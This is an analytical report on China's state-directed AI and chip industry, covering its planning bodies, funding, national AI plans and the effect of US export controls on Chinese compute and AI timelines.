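# China's state-directed AI and semiconductor drive and its effect on AI timelines

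## The question, the actors and the basic terms

China's state-directed AI and semiconductor drive is the Chinese party-state's effort, under way since 2014, to build a domestic industry for advanced chips and artificial intelligence. It uses national plans, investment funds, subsidies, computing networks and talent programs. Since October 2022, the United States and its allies have restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips, the memory used with them and the machines that make both. These export controls have given the drive much of its urgency. DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) points out that the Five-Year Plan China adopted in March 2026 is the first since the controls began and since the current kind of AI became widely known.

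State direction is the steering of firms and local governments through plans, capital, procurement, rules and infrastructure. It stops short of running the AI laboratories. Whether it works depends on what one hopes or fears from it, and there are three different things to ask:

- Does state direction replace the compute (the processing capacity for training and running AI models) that export controls take away?
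- Does it speed up the best Chinese models and bring them closer to the frontier, meaning the most capable models that exist anywhere at a given date?
- Does it bring transformative AI, which would change economies about as much as the industrial revolution did, sooner anywhere in the world?

Support for China's chipmakers does not necessarily help its AI developers. In March 2026 Nvidia restarted production of its H200 chip after Chinese customers had placed orders, and the internet company Tencent signaled that it would buy. According to the US Commerce Secretary, Nvidia had still sold no H200s to China by the end of April. Trivium China's *Beijing to pursue AI self-reliance at all costs* (2026) attributes this to Beijing's decision to protect chipmakers at the direct expense of the companies that build models. The state-run Global Times instead blamed Nvidia's terms, which required non-refundable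 payment up front. If Trivium is right, the same policy brings orders to domestic chip factories and leaves AI laboratories short of compute.

Laboratories can also get compute from chips made outside China. Mint's *Alice Huang’s China links* relays a report that a Shanghai company, Litong, has helped bring roughly 240,000 Nvidia chips into China since 2023. Litong says it obtained its resources through compliant channels. Buckley and Barnes, in *China’s spies set sights on AI chips years before Nvidia scandal*, cite officials who say the Ministry of State Security has set up a team to help firms buy or smuggle chips. Such help is a form of state support, but it does not increase domestic chip production.

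Faster progress in Chinese models would not necessarily bring transformative AI forward. Chinese developers have stayed close behind the US frontier, and narrowing the gap would not by itself change when the leader gets there. The world's timeline (the estimated date at which AI reaches a stated level of capability) would move only if a Chinese laboratory overtook the US frontier, developers elsewhere built on what Chinese laboratories publish, or rivalry made US developers move faster.

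Rivalry has moved policy in China. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the debut of ChatGPT in November 2022, together with a weak economy, led Beijing to loosen its control over AI companies. In January 2025, American policymakers and commentators called a model release by the Hangzhou laboratory DeepSeek a Sputnik moment. American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition* describes the technical advance as overstated. Such a scare could shorten timelines even if the Chinese state had contributed nothing to the model that caused it.

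The actors also have different aims. When Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang set out China's AI priorities in April 2026, he stressed self-reliance and development driven by applications, according to Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier stresses AI self-reliance, open cooperation* (2026). *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has repeatedly told investors he wants artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that outperforms experts in nearly every field. American Affairs argues that the central government has not settled on one path and is allowing several. Much of the government's support may therefore succeed in putting AI to use in factories and public offices without advancing the frontier of AI capabilities at all.

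### Who controls what

The Communist Party holds political power over all of this, and the ministries work under it. Sheehan maps the central bodies in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, but warns that parts of his account are informed speculation.

| Actor | What it controls |
| --- | --- |
| Party Central Committee, with its Politburo and commissions | Political direction and senior appointments |
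| State Council (the cabinet) | The major development plans, among them the AI plan of 2017 and the AI+ plan of 2025 |
| National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the planning commission | Coordination of AI policy among ministries, the national computing network, the carrying out of AI+ |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) | Industrial uses of AI, technical standards, a share in overseeing the national AI fund |
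| Ministry of Finance | Central money in state funds |
| Provinces and cities | Local funds, subsidies for compute, sites for data centers |
| State banks and telecom operators | Credit, data centers, stakes in laboratories |
| Huawei | Design of the leading domestic AI chips and of the systems around them |
| DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and other laboratories | Research, and the choice of which models to train and release |

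The Party works on science and technology through a commission it set up in 2023. The Wire China notes that the commission's director is Ding, the sixth-ranked member of the Party's top body, the Politburo Standing Committee. The NDRC gained its coordinating role only after ChatGPT appeared. That role is not public, and Sheehan cannot tell how well it works.

The Ministry of Finance has some control over AI funding but little say in AI policy. According to American Affairs, it oversees the National AI Industry Investment Fund with MIIT. It was not among the eight bodies that issued MIIT's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026), which included the NDRC, the internet regulator, and the ministries of education and commerce.

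Ownership of these companies doesn't reliably show who controls them. When DeepSeek first took outside money, in June 2026, investors had to pay into a partnership that Liang manages. They got no voting rights, and their money is locked up for five years. Only the state's AI fund invested directly and kept its votes, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time at a $50 billion*. The state therefore has some say in the company, but Liang still runs it.

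### The center sets goals, localities spend and compete

China's central plans contain more numerical targets than budgets. The AI+ plan, for instance, sets targets of 70 percent penetration for AI applications by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. Analysts at MERICS, a German institute that studies China, read such targets as signals to officials and firms about where to direct their efforts.

Competition among local governments turns a policy signal into spending. The national AI fund started with 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion), and provinces that want national capital usually have to commit their own. Local officials win promotion by delivering visible results in favored sectors during their terms, so they copy whatever seems to work for their neighbors. American Affairs gives the example of compute vouchers, local subsidies that pay part of a firm's bill for rented compute. The NDRC encouraged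 them in December 2023, and Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen, Chengdu and others adopted them. Cities can now bid against each other. A standard voucher is worth $140,000 to $200,000, but Hangzhou has offered as much as $1.1 million.

Scholars disagree about how top-down the system is. IGCC (2025), a report from a University of California institute, describes a highly centralized, Party-led apparatus that has almost returned to its Cold War origins. Johnson (2025), in *Beijing Accelerates State-Led AI Mobilization Under Xi’s ‘New National System’*, argues that nominally private firms must align with state priorities to get support. Cheng and Lim (2025), in *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China’s AI Development Path*, dispute the view that the system is top-down and leaves little room for other actors.

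Xi Jinping has supplied some evidence for the looser picture. In July 2025 he asked whether every province really had to develop AI, computing power and new energy vehicles, which he would have little reason to ask if his orders decided what provinces build. Some of the useful specialization also developed without instructions. Guizhou, a poor and mountainous province, became a data center hub because it has cheap hydropower and a mild climate, although the NDRC's computing network also pushed it in that direction.

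### How an AI chip is made and used

An AI chip begins as a layout of tens of billions of transistors, which engineers design with specialized software. Nvidia and Huawei both design chips, but a separate company, called a foundry, usually manufactures them. Nvidia's foundry is TSMC in Taiwan, and Huawei's is the state-owned SMIC.

The foundry builds the circuits in layers on a disc of silicon called a wafer. For each layer, a lithography machine projects a pattern onto the wafer with light, and other machines etch away or deposit material following the pattern. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines print the finest patterns, and no supplier has sold one to China. Chinese foundries use older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines and produce fine patterns by exposing the same layer several times, which takes longer and increases the chance of defects.

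Defects determine the yield, the share of manufactured chips that work. If a wafer has room for 60 large AI chips, the foundry gets 18 working chips at a yield of 30 percent and 36 at 60 percent, using the same machines and the same amount of silicon. Estimating chip output accurately from the number of wafers therefore requires knowing the yield, which foundries rarely publish.

A commercial AI chip needs both a working processor and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and supply data fast enough that it doesn't sit idle. Packaging joins the processor and memory on a common base. Processors, memory and packaging come from different production lines, and the scarcest of the three limits output. For example, a country with a million good processors but enough HBM for only 300,000 of them can finish 300,000 AI chips.

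Data centers then link thousands of finished chips into a cluster, with fast networks, cooling, power and software that splits the work among them. A laboratory uses the cluster for training, which adjusts a model's internal numbers over weeks or months until it performs well, and for inference, which runs the finished model for users. Both use the same chips, so a laboratory with many customers has fewer left for research. The Decoder reports that DeepSeek's V4 model runs on Huawei chips, which shows that those chips can be used for inference but not which chips trained the model.

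Compute is usually measured in arithmetic operations per second. One exaFLOPS (EFLOPS) is a quintillion operations per second. China's "intelligent computing" capacity stood at 2,185 EFLOPS at the end of June 2026, according to a vice minister quoted in Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026). Analysts often convert such totals into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same processing power.

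Converting exaFLOPS into a number of chips is error-prone. American Affairs equates the 190 exaFLOPS that Guizhou expects to reach in 2026 with about 47,000 H100s "for low-precision workloads", or some 4,000 trillion operations per second for each chip. That is about Nvidia's highest advertised rate for the H100, which assumes coarse 8-bit numbers and a shortcut that skips zeros. With 16-bit numbers and no shortcut, the rate is about a quarter of that. If Guizhou's planners counted this second way, the same data centers match about 190,000 H100s. A total in exaFLOPS without a stated precision can therefore be off by a factor of four, and it doesn't show how much of the capacity is in use.

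### From money to months

Several steps separate state money from a better model. The money pays for factories and machines, which produce chips. Combined with power and networks, the chips provide compute, which laboratories use for experiments and training runs to develop models. If better Chinese models arrive earlier, they reduce the number of months between a US model reaching a capability score and a Chinese model reaching the same score. Some of the money's effect can be lost at every step, and the same three tests apply at each.

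This report distinguishes announced inputs from real ones. The Wire China reports that the NDRC announced a government guidance fund of 1 trillion yuan ($138 billion) in March 2025. Such a fund takes equity stakes, usually through other funds, to serve industrial policy goals. The announced sum is only a target until investors contribute the money and managers invest it. The report also distinguishes a factory's planned capacity from the working chips it produces, and installed machines from machines in use.

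State support for AI may not reach frontier developers. A chip in a provincial data center counts toward the national total, but it does nothing for the best models if no leading laboratory rents it. *China's evolving industrial policy for AI*, a RAND study by Chan, Smith and colleagues, singles out the inefficient allocation of AI chips among companies as a form of waste. Local incentives can also draw companies away from frontier work. Hangzhou pays a company 1 million yuan for making its model open source and 5 million yuan for products with uses in manufacturing and heavy industry.

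Chan and colleagues credit private firms with most of the growth of Chinese AI and think that state support has made those firms more competitive. It is hard to say how much more competitive, because nobody can observe the same firms without the support. DeepSeek's finances illustrate the difficulty. According to 智东西's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), which relays figures from The Information, state investors supplied 2 percent of its first outside funding round and 27 percent of its second, which totaled 105.5 billion yuan. State investors, including China Mobile, China Telecom and China Life, therefore put about 28 billion yuan into the second round.

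Without the state-linked investors, DeepSeek might still have raised much of their 28 billion yuan from private ones. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) reports that the company first aimed for 50 billion yuan and doubled the target "amid overwhelming demand". But a telecom operator that runs data centers may bring more than cash, and a state shareholder may make private investors feel safer. The role of state equity is clearer in DeepSeek's earlier history. AsiaOne's *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b* recounts that the company long refused outside capital and relied on money from Liang's hedge fund. DeepSeek built V3 and R1, the models that made its name, before it turned to outside investors to pay for compute.

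## What US export controls take away

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the US export controls. Most of them require the seller to apply for a license. BIS then decides case by case or applies a "presumption of denial", which usually means refusal. Its foreign direct product rule extends the controls to goods made abroad with American technology. Its Entity List names organizations to which sellers need a license to ship a much wider range of goods.

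| Date | Step |
| --- | --- |
| 2019–2020 | Huawei and then SMIC join the Entity List |
| October 2022 | First country-wide limits on AI chips and on tools for advanced factories |
| 2023 | The Netherlands and Japan restrict chipmaking equipment; in October the US closes gaps in its chip rule and adds tools |
| December 2024 | Limits on HBM, more equipment and chipmaking software |
| April–July 2025 | The US stops sales of Nvidia's H20 chip, then allows them again |
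| January 2026 | The US opens a route to licenses for Nvidia's H200 |
| November 2026 | Limits on renting advanced chips in data centers outside China |

China has lost access to finished chips, to the tools and parts for making its own, and to services such as maintenance and cloud computing. The US has loosened some of these controls while tightening others.

### Finished chips

The October 2022 rule restricted chips that combined high processing power with fast connections to other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which had the H100's processing power but slower connections, and sold it legally in China for several months in 2023. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) point out in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* that DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models relied on the H800. The two models therefore provide little evidence of what a laboratory can do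 without American chips.

In October 2023 BIS replaced its connection speed test with one based on performance density, roughly processing power per unit of chip area, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*. Sellers could no longer escape the rule by slowing a chip's connections or dividing the same power among smaller chips. BIS also extended license requirements to 43 countries to stop companies from routing chips through them.

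Nvidia then designed the H20, which has about 15 percent of the H100's processing power but fast memory, so it is better suited to running models than to training them. In April 2025 the Trump administration began requiring a license to export it. Sales stopped, and Nvidia took a multibillion-dollar charge on unsold stock. In July the administration said it would grant licenses.

The H200 is a much larger concession. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second and total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000. TPP is a chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles, so it mostly avoids the confusion over precision that affects totals in exaFLOPS.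 The H100 and H200 both have a TPP of about 16,000.

An exporter must also meet several conditions:

- Sales to China may not delay any American order or take foundry capacity away from American customers.
- Total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of its shipments to customers in the United States.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from each shipment.
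- The buyer must screen the people who use the chips remotely.

The permission applies only to chips in China and Macau. A Chinese company that wants H200s for its own data center in Malaysia still faces a presumption of denial.

Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) calculate in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that the change could shrink the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6-fold to 3.54-fold. Their figure compares individual chips, so it reflects China's gain only if the chips arrive. In July 2026 a US official said that H200 shipments had been minimal. This is partly because Beijing limits purchases of Nvidia chips. Export controls are not responsible when China goes without chips that Washington would license but Beijing discourages companies from buying.

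### Tools, parts and foundries

The controls of October 2022 also covered equipment for factories that make advanced chips, and they barred Americans from supporting those factories without a license. The 2023 update added more machines, apparently to match new Dutch and Japanese restrictions, as Mondaq describes it. In December 2024, according to Capacity Media's *US tightens chip export controls to China hitting manufacturing equipment*, BIS extended the controls to 24 types of equipment, three software tools and some 140 organizations, including Chinese toolmakers and investment companies.

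The limits on HBM date from the same month. Two South Korean companies and one American company make nearly all of the world's supply, so Chinese chip designers have few other suppliers. Huawei's leading AI chips rely on HBM, so the limits can hold down their output even if the factory making them has enough lithography machines.

These rules have a weakness because they treat older factories differently from advanced ones. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* describes a December 2024 exception that permits limited exports to less advanced facilities under strict conditions. American lawmakers worry that Chinese companies buy machines for older factories and later move them to advanced ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026).

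Chinese designers could avoid the shortage of tools at home by ordering from a foreign foundry, but a January 2025 rule made that harder. Foundries and packaging companies must now presume that an advanced processor is a restricted AI chip unless the designer has approval or the companies can show otherwise. BIS narrowed the ways to rebut this presumption in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

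### Maintenance and rented compute

Chipmaking machines need spare parts, software updates and frequent adjustment, often by the manufacturer's own engineers. US export controls bar the American toolmakers Applied Materials, Lam and KLA from servicing machines in China's advanced factories. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* points out that the Netherlands and Japan still let their companies service machines there, including models those companies can no longer sell there. The Dutch company ASML can therefore maintain the lithography machines on which China's most advanced production depends.

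Until late 2026 the rules for cloud computing were looser still. BIS had advised that a company renting out computing capacity ships nothing to the user, and so needs no license. A Chinese laboratory could legally train a model in Southeast Asia on Nvidia chips that nobody could legally have sent to it in China. Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash* reports that the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that overseas rental would supply nearly a third of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027, and smuggling another 7 percent. If the forecast is about right, losing access to overseas rental could matter as much as many of the restrictions on chip sales.

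A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 restricts this rental. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes the rule. Suppliers need a license to send advanced chips to a data center if they know it will give a company with a Chinese headquarters or ultimate parent access to more than 12 million TPP, or about 750 H100s. The limit applies to a single data center or to several that share work, and it covers chips already in place if the operator starts renting them to Chinese customers. Operators who were already providing such access have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license.

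The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, mainly to prevent smuggling. Companies headquartered in the US are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports. Chinese companies can still rent smaller amounts of compute, and commercial recommender systems, such as those used by online stores and social media, can qualify for an exclusion. The rule will therefore mostly affect large training runs and services with many users.

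The remote-access rule may not survive a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had earlier asked Congress for a law on remote access, apparently because it thought it lacked the authority to act alone. Operators who challenge the rule could cite that request. To enforce the rule, BIS would also have to find out who ultimately owns the customers of data centers around the world.

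### Why lost tools are hardest to replace

When export controls keep a chip out of China, the loss matters less each year because newer chips are faster. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the 16-bit performance of Nvidia's data center chips doubles about every 1.43 years, so today's best chip will have about a quarter of the performance of the best chip in three years. Blocking a chipmaking machine has a longer effect, because the machine would have made chips throughout its working life. If a machine could have contributed to 20,000 AI chips a year for ten years, blocking its sale deprives China of up to 200,000 chips, most of which would have been made years after the sale.

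Chips are also easier to buy than the machines that make them. Chips are small and thousands of companies own them, so a buyer who pays enough can often find a reseller or a data center willing to deal. Advanced production requires immersion lithography machines, which are DUV machines that print through a layer of water to get finer patterns. Only ASML and Nikon of Japan sell them. The machines are very large, and a buyer needs the manufacturer's help to install them and keep them running. A higher offer doesn't help if the sellers can't get the license they need.

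China can pay its own companies to develop the chipmaking machines that export controls keep it from buying, but funding several competing projects at once can't replace years of production experience. A new machine has to work in a factory alongside hundreds of others, and its makers discover many of its faults only after it has processed large numbers of wafers. Factory managers have good reason to avoid it until then, because a bad machine lowers the yield of the whole line.

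Losing access to foreign chipmaking machines affects China slowly, because the machines it bought before the controls keep working. The effect also lasts only until Chinese toolmakers can supply replacements. After that, regaining access to foreign machines would matter much less to China, and the US would have little left to withhold.

### What could change in 2027

When ChinaTalk reviewed BIS's equipment controls in 2026, the agency had not substantively changed them since December 2024, and the November rule concerns chips, data centers and foundries. Congress is more likely than BIS to add new equipment controls. In April 2026 lawmakers of both parties introduced the MATCH Act, which would write controls into law so that no president could lift them alone.

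Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* describes the two main parts of a bill in Congress. The first would ban sales of immersion lithography machines to anyone in China, ending the distinction between old and advanced factories. The second would cover every facility of SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, with a presumption of denial for licenses to supply equipment, spare parts and technical support. The Netherlands and Japan would have 150 days to adopt equivalent rules before the US extended its own to their companies.

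Bernstein analysts think the MATCH Act could freeze China's advanced chipmaking capacity at its current level and make maintenance almost impossible, according to Liberal.gr's *Η Νομοθεσία MATCH μπλοκάρει τις φιλοδοξίες της Κίνας στους ημιαγωγούς*. They assessed a version that also banned cryogenic etching tools, but lawmakers have since removed that ban. Their forecast depends on the Netherlands and Japan complying.

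The act was not law at the end of November 2026. Congress could move faster by attaching export controls to the annual defense bill. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reports a July effort to add three such measures aimed at China. GZERO Media, in *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate*, expects a December vote on the bill, with further controls included.

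The president, by contrast, has favored looser controls. In September 2025 BIS extended the Entity List's restrictions to subsidiaries of listed companies, then suspended the change two months later. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) explains that Beijing suspended its restrictions on rare earth exports in return. The suspension of the BIS rule and the wider trade truce both run through January 10, 2027. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that Trump has suggested allowing sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced.

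### Did the controls backfire?

Some critics argue that the controls have strengthened the industry that Washington wanted to hold back. The full argument has five premises:

1. Without controls, Chinese companies would have kept buying American chips and foreign machines, because these were better.
2. Chinese suppliers would then have lacked the sales and customer feedback they needed to improve.
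3. The controls drove customers to those suppliers and led the state to pursue self-reliance.
4. Chinese suppliers have therefore improved faster than they otherwise would have.
5. The improvement is worth more to China than what the controls took away.

Nvidia long argued that selling to China would keep it dependent on American technology. GZERO Media replies that China already depends on American chips, as chip smuggling shows, and is investing heavily in its own industry anyway. Both points are true, but they describe China after years of export controls, so they can't show how much China would have invested without them.

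US export controls did not create China's state chip drive, although they may have made it larger and more urgent. China set up its national chip fund in 2014 and published Made in China 2025, an industrial plan that made chips a priority, in 2015. Jin and colleagues also find that the Five-Year Plan that began in 2016 included technological self-reliance among its national priorities. These all came before the US added Huawei to the Entity List in 2019, and well before the October 2022 controls.

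The argument is stronger for private companies. Chinese internet companies had little reason to accept worse chips and unfamiliar software just because a national plan favored domestic suppliers, but the export controls gave them one. In 2025, the US government stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip and allowed them again within four months, so a company that relied on Nvidia could lose its supply at any time. A second supplier at home became a form of insurance. The state can fund a chip factory more easily than it can create demanding customers who report faults and buy the next version.

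Earlier research cited by Jin and colleagues suggests that restrictions spurred Chinese companies to replace foreign technology. Their own study of software found that, around major US policy events, the weekly number of copies developers made of language-model code repositories rose by 0.143 per repository for those associated with China, compared with 0.012 for those associated with the US. Chinese research also shifted toward methods that save compute. Both findings suggest adaptation, but they are correlations from a period when Chinese models were also getting much better, and neither measures progress in chipmaking.

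The claim that China has come out ahead is the weakest part of the argument that the controls backfired. Restrictions on finished chips help Huawei by removing its strongest competitor from the market, but restrictions on chipmaking machines and HBM limit how many chips it can deliver to the customers it gains. The argument would be much stronger if Washington had banned only the chips. Lifting the controls now might not restore China's dependence on US chips, because Chinese companies have learned that Washington can cut off their supply and would probably keep a domestic supplier.

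## Reading the national plans since 2017

China's national AI planning began five years before the main export controls. In July 2017 the State Council issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which set goals for 2020, 2025 and 2030, including a target size for the AI industry at each date. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) gives the text in English.

| Date | Main goal | Core AI industry | Related industries | Result |
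| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 | Technology in step with the most advanced countries | over 150 billion yuan | over 1 trillion yuan | Met in image recognition, missed in language models |
| 2025 | Some technologies lead the world; AI is the main force behind industrial upgrading | over 400 billion yuan | over 5 trillion yuan | First part met, second part missed |
| 2030 | China is the world's primary AI innovation center | over 1 trillion yuan | over 10 trillion yuan | Not yet due |

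*China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) recounts that by the early 2020s Chinese companies dominated the world market for facial recognition and China published more AI research than any other country. But no Chinese developer had an equivalent to GPT-3 by the end of 2020, the year OpenAI released it. Most people in China noticed the gap in language models only when ChatGPT appeared in 2022.

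The 2017 planners did not anticipate language models. They listed natural language processing last among eight key technologies, and their eight areas of basic theory included swarm intelligence and quantum computing. Google researchers had published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, only a month earlier. According to Singer and Sheehan, Chinese leaders at the time thought of AI mainly as a set of separate applications, such as surveillance and speech recognition.

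The first part of the 2025 goal was easy to meet, because it required only that "some technologies and applications" lead the world. Facial recognition might have been enough. DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, was stronger evidence, since it performed about as well as the best American models. The second part, that AI become the main force behind industrial upgrading, was more demanding. China probably had not met it by August 2025, when the State Council set a similar but weaker goal for 2030, that AI-based industries should be a major source of growth. The 2025 goals also included a first set of AI laws and ethical rules. Regulators have since issued binding rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI, but Beijing has put off a general AI law.

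The industry targets are the least useful part of the plan for judging progress, because the State Council did not define which companies count as "core" or "related". The targets for related industries are roughly 7 to 12 times those for the core, so whether China meets them could depend on whether statisticians include carmakers, for example.

Even where China met a goal, the plan may not have been the cause. Triolo and Goodrich (2018), in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead*, point out that Chinese technology giants had invested heavily in AI well before the government set targets. In November 2017 the science ministry chose four companies, often called the "national team", to lead one field each: Baidu in self-driving cars, Alibaba in city management, Tencent in medical imaging and iFlytek in speech. All four were already leaders. The ministry added the computer vision company SenseTime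 in 2018 and had 15 companies on the list by 2019. Two of today's best-known laboratories, DeepSeek and Moonshot, were founded in 2023. Alibaba now makes some of China's best models, but the ministry had chosen it for software that manages things like traffic.

Being on the national team did not protect a company from the rest of the government. Singer and Sheehan describe how Beijing turned against its technology companies between 2020 and 2022. Regulators fined Alibaba $2.8 billion and stopped its affiliate Ant Group from going public, although the 2017 plan was still in force.

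### How a plan works without a budget

The 2017 plan had no dedicated budget. The State Council told ministries to fund it from "existing finances" and gave the market the main role in allocating resources. It also set up an office in the science ministry to carry out the plan and called for yearly assessments.

Ministries then turned the goals into measurable targets. DigiChina's *Translation* shows that MIIT's three-year action plan, published in December 2017, set concrete metrics for the industry. Provinces and cities wrote their own AI strategies, built research parks and offered subsidies to attract companies. Their officials already needed visible results to win promotion, and the plan set out which results would count. This gave mayors a reason to spend on AI parks rather than on drains, which they could not present as a national priority.

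State investors also responded to the plan. China had been building up government venture funds since 2005, and between 2013 and 2018 it created an average of 238 a year. Singer and Sheehan argue that the plan's innovation was to redirect this system toward AI. They also report that Chinese companies' share of global equity funding for AI start-ups rose from 11 percent in 2016 to 48 percent in 2017. The plan can explain only part of that increase, because it came out in late July.

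Banks also respond to the plans. When the government published its latest Five-Year Plan in March 2026, some major banks were aiming to increase loans to innovative companies by about 30 percent, according to Paul Triolo of the Asia Society in DigiChina's forum. Loans to small and medium-sized technology companies had reached 3.63 trillion yuan by the end of 2025, but that total covers every kind of technology, so it is a poor measure of how much credit AI developers get.

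Some companies move before the plan is final. Charles Sun of Yale gives the example of Zhipu, a Beijing laboratory that adapted its models to Huawei and Cambricon chips. Zhipu did not need to be ordered to switch, because it wanted contracts from public-sector customers, who effectively require models to run on domestic hardware.

Local governments can move well ahead of the central government. Liaoning, a northeastern province with a lot of heavy industry, responded to the AI+ initiative by setting a target of a 100 billion yuan AI industry by 2027, combining Shenyang's factories with Dalian's technology companies. Singer and Sheehan reported this in July 2025, a month before the State Council published AI+ in detail and before the country had a numerical target for it. At the time, they called AI+ a "policy meme", a rallying cry that gave no ministry a specific job.

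Liaoning's target of 100 billion yuan is a quarter of the 2017 plan's 2025 target for the national core AI industry. If all 31 provincial-level governments on the mainland set the same target, the total would be 3.1 trillion yuan, three times the national target for 2030. None of China's leading laboratories is based in Liaoning, so the province could reach its target without any effect on the frontier.

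Officials in this system are good at delivering what their superiors measure, but they neglect the rest. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, writing in the DigiChina forum, describes local governments racing to build data centers to meet their targets, often with no regard for demand or the power grid's capacity. The central government has since had to call for "orderly" construction.

### AI+ and the 15th Five-Year Plan

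The State Council's AI+ opinions of August 2025 mostly promote the use of AI, in science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. The adoption targets of 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030 apply to "new generation" smart devices and AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks for a user. The devices include AI phones, computers, connected cars and wearables. The text, available in English as CSET's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), gives no method for measuring adoption.

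China could therefore make a lot of progress toward the 90 percent target just by replacing old phones. A household that buys a phone with a built-in assistant might count as much as a factory that redesigns its production line around AI. The targets show what officials want to encourage, but they are a poor measure of how much AI changes the economy, and they don't measure how good the best models are.

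The opinions include some help for developers. The State Council called for better AI chips, very large computing clusters and research into new model designs, and encouraged universities to give students course credit for open-source work. It promised more fiscal support without naming a sum, and told local governments to adapt the initiative to their own conditions.

More detailed plans soon followed. The NDRC and the National Energy Administration wrote one for the energy sector, translated in CSET's *Promoting the High-Quality Development of “Artificial Intelligence+” Energy*. MIIT's plan for manufacturing includes selecting 1,000 model companies for others to copy. Local officials can meet a target like that by nominating firms, which is much easier than helping to train a frontier model.

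AI is also far more prominent in the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026 to 2030). Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute counts 52 mentions of AI, compared with six in the previous plan. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) quotes researcher Meicen Sun, who recalls that five years earlier Chinese science policymakers mainly worried about falling too far behind the United States. Many researchers see more confidence in the new plan.

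The *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)* promises "unconventional measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips, in the English version by EUCLERA, an EU-China legal project. Under these measures, the state will let teams compete for research projects, have several teams work on the same problem at once, and explore prizes and subsidies paid only after a team succeeds. It will also get new products into use early so that their makers can improve them. This could help domestic toolmakers, because factories have been reluctant to try their machines.

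Triolo notes that the plan has no headline target for chip performance or production capacity. Made in China 2025 had drawn foreign attention partly because of its numerical goals for self-sufficiency. Without such a target, officials have less reason to inflate results, but it is also harder for outsiders to check progress. Schaefer doubts that the state can do much more to speed up advanced chipmaking, which she thinks has become an engineering problem. She expects more progress from using existing chips better. The plan's strongest language is about advanced chipmaking, which is where further state direction would help least if she is right.

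The plan also gives leading companies more freedom to choose technical approaches, select partners and distribute funds in publicly funded research. Ben Murphy of CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, sees this as an admission that discoveries in state universities still don't reach the companies that could use them. He also finds the plan short on specifics, such as who decides which companies get access to state-funded data.

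### Is Beijing aiming at AGI?

The wording of the plans doesn't settle whether Beijing is trying to build AGI. In the 15th Five-Year Plan, the government promises to explore "pathways towards general AI" and, in a passage on brain science, to build a "brain-inspired general intelligence system". Johanna Costigan, an editor of the DigiChina forum, explains that the Chinese term, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, translates as "general-purpose AI". The term can describe a tool with many uses, so a Chinese official who praises it may only have a good chatbot in mind. American definitions of AGI, by contrast, usually involve human-like intelligence.

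Most of the evidence suggests that China's leaders care more about adoption than about AGI. Neither the AI+ opinions nor the government's 2026 work report, which sets priorities for the year, mentions AGI. Costigan infers that Beijing considers AGI worth exploring over several years but not urgent. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes officials as focused on widespread domestic use of AI that they can monitor and steer. The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* finds that the Five-Year Plan puts broad deployment ahead of an exclusive focus on the frontier.

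China's leaders have practical reasons for this preference. Enikos' *Σι Τζινπίνγκ* (2026), a Greek account of New York Times reporting, explains that the population is shrinking and aging, so Beijing wants robots to take over work as people retire. Beijing also hopes AI can bring specialist medical care to poor rural areas. Neither goal requires AI that matches experts in every field.

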